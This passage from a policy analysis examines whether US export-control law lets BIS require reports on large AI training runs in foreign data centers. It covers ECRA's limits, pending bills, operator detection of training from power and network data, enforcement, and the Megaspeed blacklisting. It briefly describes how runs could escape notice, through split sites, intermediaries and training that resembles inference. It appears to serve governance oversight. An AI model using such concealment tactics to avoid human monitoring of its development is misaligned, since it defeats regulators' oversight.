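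But the government would learn almost nothing about training from the bill. The ban covers exports, reexports and transfers within a country, so the Norwegian operator could keep renting out the 32,500 chips it already has. The bill requires quarterly public reports on data centers' finances, water, energy, noise and wages, but not on their customers or training runs. The Secretary of Energy could use subpoenas and inspections to check the reports.

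*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a different bill, names export controls as one way to stop anyone in the world from developing superintelligence. It also proposes a new federal agency to monitor frontier AI systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". Such an agency could clearly use reports from foreign operators, but the summary does not mention such reports.

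Senator Jim Banks' AI OVERWATCH Act would instead speed up exports to allies for trusted American companies that meet "strong security and ownership standards", according to a summary from his office (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). These companies would accept conditions in return for easier access to foreign markets. But the standards concern who owns and protects the chips, and the summary doesn't mention reports on training.

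The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the diffusion rule mainly because of its quotas and the burdens it placed on sales. The association would presumably dislike a reporting condition too, but the condition would cost its members far less than a quota.

### Putting the duty on the developer instead

The developer knows far more about the training run than the data center operator does, including how many operations are planned, whether the run starts from an existing model and whether part of the work is happening elsewhere. The developer is also in San Francisco, where US officials can reach it, which raises the question of why they would ask the Norwegian operator for this information.

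A US developer that rents chips abroad may export nothing that needs a license, and BIS cannot put a reporting condition on exports that don't need one. The data center operator buys the chips, and the developer uses them remotely from the United States. The developer can bring the finished weights home freely, and since BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the size of the training run no longer determines whether it needs a license to send them to another country.

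BIS could more easily impose a reporting condition when the developer owns the chips. In Malaysia, it already excludes American companies from the license requirement in exchange for reports from the exporter. It could also require the American recipient to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations on those chips. That would be a small change to an existing rule, and developers might well accept it because the alternative is to apply for a license.

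A trusted-company program like the one in Banks' bill could go further. BIS could offer members quick approval for exports to allies and in return require them to report all their large training runs worldwide, including those on rented chips. The biggest American cloud companies train their own models and ship chips to many countries, so they would have good reason to join. A developer that rents all its computing power would gain nothing from membership and could stay out.

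The government could also order developers to report without using export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed this in September 2024 in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that "covered U.S. persons" would have reported to BIS every quarter and answered its follow-up questions. Omaar writes that the reports would have covered a model's development, ownership and cybersecurity, and that companies with large computing clusters would also have had to report.

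Since this duty depended on who the developer was, it would presumably have covered the run in Norway as well as the one in Johor. BIS based the proposal mainly on the Defense Production Act and an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS adopted the rule.

In this version of the example, the developer rents in an allied country, so a direct reporting duty is clearly the better tool. It needs no chip license and no cooperation from Norway, but BIS would have to rely solely on what the developer reports.

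BIS could compare the developer's report with one from the data center operator. At full speed, 32,500 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in 90 days. If the developer reported a run of 10²⁶ operations, the chips would have averaged 40 percent of full speed, which is normal. If it reported 10²⁵, they would have averaged 4 percent, and BIS would have good reason to ask what the developer had done with the rest of the computing power it paid for.

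## Whether US law allows such a condition

ECRA doesn't mention AI training, so BIS would have to justify a reporting condition under its general powers over exports. It could probably require a foreign operator to name its large customers and state how many chips each one rents. Requiring the operator to report the size of a customer's training run would be harder to defend, particularly if the customer is American and BIS mainly wants to monitor AI development.

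### What Congress let BIS control

Congress stated in ECRA's policy section (U.S. Code, Title 50) that the United States is to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US national security, or to serve important foreign policy goals. The section also lists narrower purposes, such as stopping terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure, and preserving the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States.

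The last paragraph of the statement allows BIS to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. A court would more likely ask whether a control fits the statement as a whole than require it to further every objective. The objectives include coordinating with allies, strengthening the defense industry and keeping American companies competitive. Hardly any rule does all of that, so a literal reading would invalidate almost every control BIS has.

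ECRA then gives the government power over two things. One is the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, whether an American or a foreigner makes the transfer. The other is the activities of US persons anywhere in the world, even if no item moves, but only activities relating to:

- nuclear explosive devices;
- missiles;
- chemical or biological weapons;
- plants for making chemical weapons precursors;
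- foreign maritime nuclear projects; and
- foreign military, security or intelligence services.

Training an AI model is not on the list. BIS could use this power if a developer in San Francisco trained a model for a foreign intelligence service, but it could not use it to make the developer report an ordinary commercial training run. BIS therefore has to base the condition on its power over the chips.

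### Conditions, records and reports

US law gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) broad power to set license conditions. Under the licensing provisions in the U.S. Code, BIS may require licenses for controlled items, including by "imposing conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons." A condition can therefore bind a Malaysian data center operator even if the chip seller applied for the license. BIS may also demand information from US and foreign persons if it is "necessary to carry out this subchapter," meaning the export control part of the Export Control Reform Act. For enforcement, it can require "books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to that part.

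*Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, part 750 of the EAR, allows BIS to ask an applicant to accept proposed conditions while the application is pending. The time they spend negotiating does not count toward BIS's 90-day limit for resolving the application. Part 750 also makes the licensee responsible for all of the license's terms except those directed at another party. The licensee must tell that party about those terms in writing and, if the license requires it, get a written acknowledgment.

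If Nvidia held the license for a shipment to Johor, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could impose a reporting duty on the Malaysian operator. Nvidia would inform the operator of the duty and obtain its signature. The same regulation lists "a reporting requirement that must be made by the ultimate consignee" as an example of a condition specific to the recipient, so BIS evidently regards such duties as ordinary. BIS also requires people abroad who must keep records under a license to produce those records.

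BIS may impose conditions "with respect to" a license. An operator could argue that this wording limits the conditions to chips shipped under the license and excludes the thousands of older chips in the same building. BIS could answer that a training run using both sets of chips concerns the licensed ones too, but its argument would be much weaker if the run used only older chips.

### The case for the condition

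BIS's best argument is that it cannot enforce its existing rules without knowing who uses the chips. Suppose a Malaysian operator has 40,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 633 million. Under the remote access rule, the operator needs a license if it supplies more than 12 million TPP to customers from D:5 countries and Macau:

12 million ÷ 633 million ≈ 1.9 percent

To confirm that the operator is under that limit, BIS has to account for the other 98 percent of the site. A report that an American developer rents 32,500 of the chips would account for most of it and let BIS concentrate on the remaining 7,500. On this view, information about a lawful customer is necessary because it helps BIS find unlawful ones.

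The argument works well for customers' names and chip counts but less well for training runs, because BIS can establish that a developer is not Chinese without knowing how many models it is training.

BIS needs a different argument for that, and the best candidate is the risk of theft. A newly trained frontier model in Johor would be an obvious target for Chinese intelligence, and a stolen copy could help a foreign military. If BIS knew where the largest training runs were, it could check that those sites were secure. This argument fits ECRA's military purposes fairly well. But BIS removed its control on the weights of large models in November 2026, so it would have to explain why it needs to know about models it no longer thinks worth controlling by size.

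BIS can also cite as precedent the 2024 program's customer reports and the January 2026 terms on models that Chinese cloud customers train. Asking for a report is less restrictive than limiting models or refusing to license the chips.

Congress seems to have expected some of what such a condition would require. Under ECRA, other agencies help review BIS's policies on "end-use monitoring," and BIS must describe that monitoring in its annual report to Congress. ECRA's confidentiality provisions also protect information that companies submit under "a recordkeeping or reporting requirement."

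### The case against it

The most serious objection is that BIS would be using a foreign company to get around a limit on its power over Americans. Congress gave BIS authority over only a short list of US persons' activities. An opponent would argue that if BIS cannot order the San Francisco developer to report its training run, it should not be able to get the same facts by making the foreign data center report them as a condition of its chip license.

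BIS would reply that it is regulating the operator, which wants controlled chips and can refuse the terms, and that the developer would have no new duty and could train whatever it liked. This reply is reasonable if the operator reports only facts it already has, such as the size of the rental, but weaker if the operator must question the developer about its plans, because the developer then has to answer or find another data center.

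The word "necessary" is also a problem. BIS's catch-all power lets it take "any other action" only if the action is necessary to carry out ECRA and no other law prohibits it. BIS's November exclusion for American companies in five countries suggests that it considers them low-risk. But the exclusion is "subject to reporting," as Morrison Foerster puts it, so BIS evidently finds some reports about American companies useful.

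Opponents could also cite ECRA's requirement that BIS keep reporting costs down as far as is consistent with "effective enforcement and compilation of useful trade statistics." A count of training runs is not a trade statistic, so BIS would have to justify collecting it as an aid to enforcement.

The condition's legality could also depend on how BIS uses the reports. BIS may share licensing information case by case with agencies that have no role in enforcing export controls. Officials who test AI models for dangerous abilities would presumably want to know about a run of 10²⁶ operations. But if BIS routinely sent them the reports and made no use of the information for its own work, an operator could plausibly argue that export control was a pretext.

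These objections are stronger for Norway than for Malaysia. BIS already requires licenses for Malaysia because it fears diversion, so a reporting condition would only add a term to a license that already has an export control purpose. For Norway, BIS would have to create a license requirement mainly to waive it for operators that agree to report. ECRA allows exceptions to license requirements "as warranted," but the requirement itself is supposed to restrict exports that could do harm. It is hard to see how a requirement restricts exports if BIS hopes everyone will qualify for the exception.

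The AI diffusion rule's exemption for allied buyers worked in a similar way, but BIS dropped the rule before its legal basis was properly tested. BIS also had a better reason then, because it wanted to keep chips and models from outsiders, whereas the condition would require information about a developer that BIS was willing to let train models.

BIS would have a stronger legal case for the condition if it stated the danger it wants to prevent, asked every large customer the same questions regardless of nationality, and left out anything it could not use to catch diversion or protect a site.

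### Why a challenge would be hard to bring

A company that objects to a federal rule can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. It can argue that the agency had no authority, ignored the evidence or failed to ask for public comment. But ECRA generally exempts BIS from most of the APA, including section 553, on public comment, and sections 701 through 706, on judicial review.

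The exemption dates back at least to the Export Administration Act of 1979, an earlier law behind these controls. The National Academies noted that the act was the only major export control statute that exempted the Commerce Department from judicial review under the APA. *Judicial Review of Export Control Determinations*, by Pinkert and Blanford, analyzed proposals for reform under that act.

In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a notice that treated control of trade across US borders as a foreign affairs function, which would exempt it from parts of the APA. Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) cites a lawyer who imagined a judge responding that the court decides whether the exemption applies. The notice makes little difference for BIS, because ECRA already contains an APA exemption.

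BIS's regulation *Judicial review of agency action* lets the government show classified evidence to the court in a lawsuit without showing it to the other side. But BIS cannot use a regulation to restore a right to sue that Congress took away, so a challenger would need one of the claims that Congress left available.

#### A clear excess of authority

Courts can still stop an agency that plainly goes beyond its statute, but challenges on this ground rarely succeed. The Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

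Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, challenged BIS's authority under ECRA after BIS put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The company argued that BIS could list foreign parties over threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not over human rights abuses. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company was unlikely to show that BIS had violated a clear command in the statute. An operator objecting to a reporting condition would have a similar problem, because it could show that the condition fits ECRA awkwardly but could not point to any sentence that forbids it.

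#### Constitutional rights

The Constitution still applies, but it would not help the Malaysian operator much. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the operator could not easily object that BIS was forcing it to speak.

The American developer has constitutional rights, but most of the information would come from the operator's own business records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's records of his account. The Court has since protected some sensitive records, such as a phone's location history. A developer might argue that its training plans deserve similar protection, but a count of rented chips looks much more like the bank records in *Miller*.

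#### A defense against a fine

ECRA's exemption from the APA does not cover civil penalties. BIS can fine a company only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and a court can then review the fine under the APA. The court would decide for itself what ECRA means, and could rule against BIS without finding that it had violated a clear command.

An operator could therefore get its best chance to challenge the condition by ignoring it, waiting for BIS to impose a fine, and then arguing that the condition was illegal. But BIS can revoke a license without notice and might put the operator on the Entity List, so few companies would risk their supply of chips to avoid filing a form.

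#### Paperwork

A more modest claim, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, might work better. The Act generally requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people the same questions. Without a valid approval number, the agency cannot penalize anyone for failing to answer. ECRA does not exempt BIS from this law. BIS could fix the problem by getting approval, so the claim would delay the reports more than stop them.

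ECRA also requires the president to notify one committee in each chamber of Congress in advance of proposed amendments to the EAR and explain the reasons. This requirement doesn't apply to a condition in a single license, which BIS could add without the public ever knowing. That would be the easiest and least accountable way for BIS to start.

### The Nvidia and AMD payments

The Trump administration has already attached a much more unusual term to chip exports. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, chiefly Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in exchange for export licenses.

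ECRA seems to forbid making payment a condition of a license. According to the U.S. Code, "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The government could argue that the companies volunteered, or that they would pay for sales rather than for the processing of an application. Both arguments are weak, because if a company gets a license by agreeing to pay, the payment is closely connected to the government's consideration of its application.

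The Constitution also bars taxes on goods "exported from any State." That objection is less certain here, because many of the chips are made in Taiwan and can go to China without passing through an American state.

Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation setting out the payment. There was therefore no rule to challenge, and the two companies had little reason to sue over a deal that let them back into a large market. For the H200, the government switched to the 25 percent tariff. Because a tariff rests on trade law instead of ECRA, the government could at least argue that it was not charging for a license.

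A reporting condition has a much stronger legal basis than the 15 percent payment, because Congress banned license fees but expressly let BIS set conditions and demand information. BIS's power to refuse a license is not enough to justify the condition, because if BIS could attach any term to a license it could have refused, the fee ban would be pointless.

The payments are better evidence of what BIS could impose without a legal challenge than of what the law permits, since an illegal term can last for years if everyone bound by it prefers to comply. A Malaysian operator that needs 32,500 chips would probably sign a reporting condition without challenging it in court, just as Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay.

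### Bills before Congress

Congress could remove most of the legal doubt with a sentence authorizing BIS to collect reports about large training runs on controlled chips, whoever the customer is. The chip bills closest to passing would not give BIS that authority.

On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott approved adding three export control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Both chambers still have to pass the final text. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, report that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version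 of the bill by mid-October.

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on a reporting condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Little, because the remote access language is aimed at Chinese companies |
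| Chip Security Act | Require location checks or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Useful precedent, but no reports on customers |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | None |

#### Remote access

The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that the House passed in January 2026, would add remote access to the activities BIS can control under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. That would settle the old question of whether BIS can directly regulate the rental of computing power. The remote access language in the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Senator Dave McCormick backs, addresses the same problem.

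The House bill, however, concerns access by foreign persons, so it would not reach an American developer that logs in to a Norwegian data center from San Francisco. The bill could even hurt BIS's case, because an opponent could argue that Congress considered remote access, gave BIS power over foreigners and deliberately left Americans out. BIS would answer that requiring a report does not restrict access, but its case would be stronger if Congress addressed American customers explicitly.

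#### Location checks

The Chip Security Act would have a wider reach. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to any foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted the chips.

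The quoted requirement does not depend on whether the chips need a license, so it appears to cover the Norwegian operator as well as the Malaysian one. Congress could attach a reporting duty to chips in the same way, which would avoid requiring a license for Norway only to waive it.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips as methods the department could choose from. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet the requirements, but Nvidia did not confirm this.

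Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill's "periodic" audits, unlike random ones, could give an operator time to move incriminating equipment. This is a sensible worry about smuggling, but even a surprise audit would show that the chips were in the building without necessarily revealing who was using them.

#### Frontier AI bills

A law aimed at AI developers could cover training abroad without involving chip exports. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one such bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing program and provide information on request. Its definition of a developer depends on building such a model for interstate or foreign commerce, not on where the computers are. So the San Francisco developer would appear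 to be covered whether it trained in Norway, Malaysia or Virginia.

That would give the government the developer's account of the run, but not the operator's. To get the operator's, Congress might look to the Defense Production Act, which BIS used as the basis for its 2024 proposal to make developers report. The act lets the president require reports from "any person" as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion." That standard is broader than ECRA's, but the reports must still serve the act's purposes, and it could be hard to compel a foreign company with no business in the United States.

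The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the day before the training run in the example would begin. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed both chambers by then.

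## Detecting training runs and enforcing reports abroad

BIS could get useful reports only from operators that can recognize a large training run and have something to lose by hiding it. Most operators could tell that a customer is probably training a large model, though many could not tell how large it is. BIS can severely penalize an operator that deceives it, but may take a long time to discover the deception.

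### What an operator can see

A data center operator can learn a lot about a customer's work without reading the customer's code or data. It knows who signed the contract, how many chips the customer has and for how long. It also meters the electricity and can measure how much traffic crosses its network.

These records can point to a training run because training uses chips in an unusual way. The developer typically spreads many copies of the model across thousands of chips. Each copy works through a different batch of text, and then all the copies pool their adjustments to the weights before starting the next batch. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, produces two terabytes of adjustments per batch. The operator would therefore see heavy traffic among all the customer's machines and power use that rises and falls across the whole cluster at once, day and night, for months.

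Running a finished model looks different from training one. At two bytes per weight, a model of that size fills the memory of 25 H100s, so the 32,500 chips in the Johor example could hold 1,300 separate copies. These copies would have little reason to communicate with each other. They would mostly answer requests from outside and would be busier when users are awake.

Traffic in and out of the building is less helpful than one might expect. To reach 10²⁶ operations, a trillion-weight model needs about 17 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 68 terabytes. Spread over the 90 days of the run, that is:

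68 terabytes ÷ 7.776 million seconds ≈ 8.7 megabytes per second

A good home internet connection can carry that much.

Power and traffic readings do not contain the model's weights, design or training data, which developers most want to protect. The readings can still be commercially sensitive, since a competitor would want to know that a rival has just begun a three-month run.

Estimating the size of a run is harder. At full speed, 32,500 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If they average 30 percent of that speed, the run totals 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 50 percent it totals 1.25 × 10²⁶. An operator that doesn't know how efficiently its customer uses the chips therefore can't tell whether the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

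Newer training methods also make training harder to recognize. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer trains it on the attempts that worked. Most of the chips may be producing attempts, which looks a lot like running a finished model.

### What it cannot see

How much an operator can record depends on what it is renting out.

| What the customer rents | What the operator can normally record | What it would have to ask |
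|---|---|---|
| Time on the operator's own cloud | Which chips each job used, for how long, and how busy they were | What the job was for |
| Whole servers | Number of chips, rental dates, power and network traffic | How busy the chips were, and with what |
| Space and power for the customer's own servers | Power use, and traffic entering and leaving | How many chips there are, of what type, and who uses them |

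Large developers tend to want whole servers or whole buildings, so the operators that serve the most important customers may have the least detailed records. A landlord that supplies 45 megawatts can guess that its tenant has roughly 32,000 H100s. But newer chips do more work for the same power, so the guess could be well off if the landlord doesn't know which chips the tenant uses.

An intermediary hides the real customer's name. If the San Francisco developer rents through a cloud company, the operator can see that somebody is training a large model but must rely on the cloud company to identify the customer.

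Splitting a training run among sites hides its size. Training normally needs very fast connections between chips, which favors a single site, but researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that these methods could make training runs harder to detect and shut down. Each data center operator might see only a medium-sized customer with a steady connection to another location.

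### Research on using cloud companies as a check

The idea of giving cloud companies this role comes from know-your-customer rules, which require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious ones. Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar rules for AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The US government would set a threshold of computing power, adjust it as technology changed, and require providers to keep records on customers above it and report high-risk ones. They argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut it off at any time.

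Heim and other colleagues took the idea further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argued that providers could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules against them. The paper separates three technical tasks:

- identity verification, or establishing who the customer is;
- workload classification, or telling whether the customer is training a model or running one; and
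- compute accounting, or estimating how much computing power the work used.

They concluded that providers could do much of the classification and accounting with information they already had and that was not confidential.

The November 2026 rule already requires foreign operators to do a version of all three for some Chinese customers, so they would use the same skills on a different group if they had to report American training runs.

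More recent work addresses cases where the company being checked might lie. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues considered how rival governments could check each other's large AI projects without exposing secrets. They described six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. They cautioned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

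Most of that would be excessive for a license condition. BIS is not trying to catch a hostile government hiding a weapons program, and an American developer that expects its training run to be reported has little reason to disguise it from the data center operator. BIS could probably catch most false reports by requiring operators to keep their contracts, bills, power readings and network totals for several years, and occasionally comparing those records with what the operators had reported. If an operator reported 5,000 chips in a building that drew 45 megawatts, BIS could spot the discrepancy without a special device.

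### How BIS can check and punish

BIS inspects foreign data centers mainly through end-use checks. Its officials may visit a buyer before they approve a license or after the chips arrive (a post-shipment verification). They can count the chips and ask what they are for. To check a report about a customer's training run, they would also need the operator's contracts and power records, so BIS would be wise to make access to those a license condition.

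BIS normally needs the host government's cooperation to check a company abroad. Under a policy it announced in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to it more difficult. After another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. This gives the company a reason to lobby its government to allow the check.

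If the operator breaks the condition, BIS can revoke its license or its approved status under the VEU program. Revocation stops the operator from getting new chips but does not affect those it is already running.

BIS can also fine the operator. ECRA allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction behind the violation. If that transaction were the purchase of 32,500 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, the maximum penalty would be almost $2 billion. BIS would never get that much for a late form, and it could struggle to collect anything from a company with no assets in the United States.

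A denial order is harsher because it bars a company from taking part in transactions involving anything subject to the EAR, and bars others from supplying or servicing such items for it. BIS can issue a temporary order without a hearing, initially for up to 180 days, to prevent an imminent violation. A denial order could seriously hurt even an operator that wants no more chips, because it would lose access to spare parts and repairs.

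The Entity List is more flexible because BIS specifies which items suppliers need a license to send to a listed company and decides how strictly to review applications. The EAR's examples of conduct that can justify a listing include refusing to provide information, or lying, about the parties to a transaction during an end-use check. An operator that lied to an inspector about its tenants might therefore qualify for listing.

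All these penalties work best against operators that depend on American technology and expect to keep buying it. Most large data centers do.

### How much checking BIS can do

BIS has few people abroad. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have noted that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS may have added staff since, but Malaysia alone had 55 operating data centers in November 2026, out of 117 approved projects, according to a caption in The Business Times. An officer inspecting one a week would need more than a year to visit all 55.

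The government has been more active against smugglers. The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a March indictment, probably one of these cases, over servers assembled in the United States and allegedly diverted to China. But these cases are about missing hardware. To prove that an operator understated a customer's training run, investigators would need evidence of how the customer used chips that never moved.

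### Megaspeed: what happened

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as a spinoff of the Chinese gaming business 7Road, is the best recent test of BIS's reach. It was one of Nvidia's biggest chip customers, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026).

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

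Singapore had been investigating separately since February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police investigated whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. In February 2026 they concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offense over those declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, so they issued her a warning and barred her from returning. Their investigation of the company and six other people continues.

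The two governments describe the BIS visit differently. In their joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments call it an "enforcement action" they carried out with Singaporean law enforcement. The Singaporean ministry calls it a voluntary check and says Singapore first learned of the US interest in Megaspeed through it. BIS evidently gained access because the company agreed.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, shows why chip sellers need to screen foreign customers. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether the company had helped Chinese firms evade export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

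BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. They will need a license for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

### What is alleged and what is established

News reports about Megaspeed often combine two allegations that raise very different legal questions. If the company smuggled chips into China, that was illegal when it happened. If it kept the chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies, US rules may well have allowed it until November 19, 2026, although BIS now disputes that for some earlier deployments.

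The US government has not publicly established that any chips reached China. BIS cited only a "significant risk" of diversion when it listed the companies. Reports up to the time of the listing mention no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The company had hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could show where the chips are but not who has used them.

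Malaysia's trade ministry confirmed that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, brought its own servers and chips into rented data centers (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor. The landlord, YTL Power, denied helping China obtain the chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls (SoyaCincau, 2026, *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*).

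BIS also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Reuters identified as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights.

### How the blacklist worked

The listing came 17 months after BIS visited Megaspeed. The criminal case may explain part of the delay, since EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) describes Commerce stopping its own inquiry to make way for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead blamed the Commerce Department and said publicly that other departments had pushed for a listing. A week before the listing, Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days.

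Lawyers and former officials then argued over what the listing covered. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS had left out a footnote that often makes clear that a listing extends to foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, formerly of the National Security Council, therefore questioned whether the listing could stop Megaspeed from buying chips made in Taiwan. BIS replied that its rules on advanced chips already apply worldwide. BIS is probably right about the chips, because its foreign direct product rule for them has no real geographical limit.

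BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry could find no such company there. According to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), it is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. An operator in Jakarta trying to comply might miss it when searching the list by country. BIS made this mistake after a two-year investigation, so it should expect some mistakes in the customer reports it receives from operators.

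Within a day, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that the country's investment agency would notify every data center operator of the listing and advise them not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies. Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) calls this an order, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* quotes the ministry as using the word "advising".

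Malaysia's advice went further than the listing. BIS's restrictions apply to sending controlled goods, software and technology to Speedmatrix. They do not generally stop a Malaysian landlord from providing floor space and electricity for servers that are already there, unless the chips arrived illegally and the landlord knows it. If landlords follow the advice, Speedmatrix could lose the use of chips that BIS cannot easily switch off.

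At least one landlord, the Singapore-based data center company DayOne, is dropping a tenant. DayOne told its lenders that it was ending its contract with Speedmatrix, which leased 18 megawatts from it, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 18 megawatts could run about 13,000 H100s, with a combined TPP roughly 17 times the November rule's limit. The chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven and a half months at 40 percent of full speed. It is unclear how much of that capacity Speedmatrix had filled.

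### Lessons for customer screening

DayOne began contacting lenders on November 24, the day after BIS announced the listing. It is preparing to sell shares in the United States, so it may be unusually eager to please American regulators. But lenders were nervous even before BIS acted. Teoh (2026) reported on November 13, in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that bankers estimated about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled. A bank can demand a list of tenants without BIS's help, and an operator that needs a billion dollars for its next building will probably provide one.

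Ordinary customer screening would have been less effective. A landlord checking Speedmatrix would have found a Malaysian company owned by a Singaporean one. US officials had spent more than a year investigating who was behind Megaspeed, and a landlord's compliance department was unlikely to learn more in a week. If the New York Times is right that Alibaba was using the chips, the landlord would also have needed to know that, and only Speedmatrix could have told it.

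In its November rule, BIS requires "data centers" to perform due diligence on their customers but does not make clear whether that means the landlord that owns the building, the tenant that owns the servers, or both. A duty to report US developers would be ambiguous in the same way. If the San Francisco developer had rented chips from Speedmatrix, the landlord would have seen only a tenant drawing 18 megawatts. BIS should therefore put the duty on whoever controls the servers and require the landlord only to identify that company.

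The Entity List would also be a poor way to enforce such a duty. Malaysia and DayOne cut off a company that the US government suspected of helping China. They might be much less cooperative if BIS blacklisted a respectable operator for failing to report an American customer. Listing the operator could also disrupt that customer's training. In the middle of a three-month run, the operator could be unable to replace failed chips, and the customer could need a license to send it certain software. Operators would know that BIS was reluctant to list them, so a modest fine or a delay to the next chip license would be a more believable threat.

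### Objections from host governments

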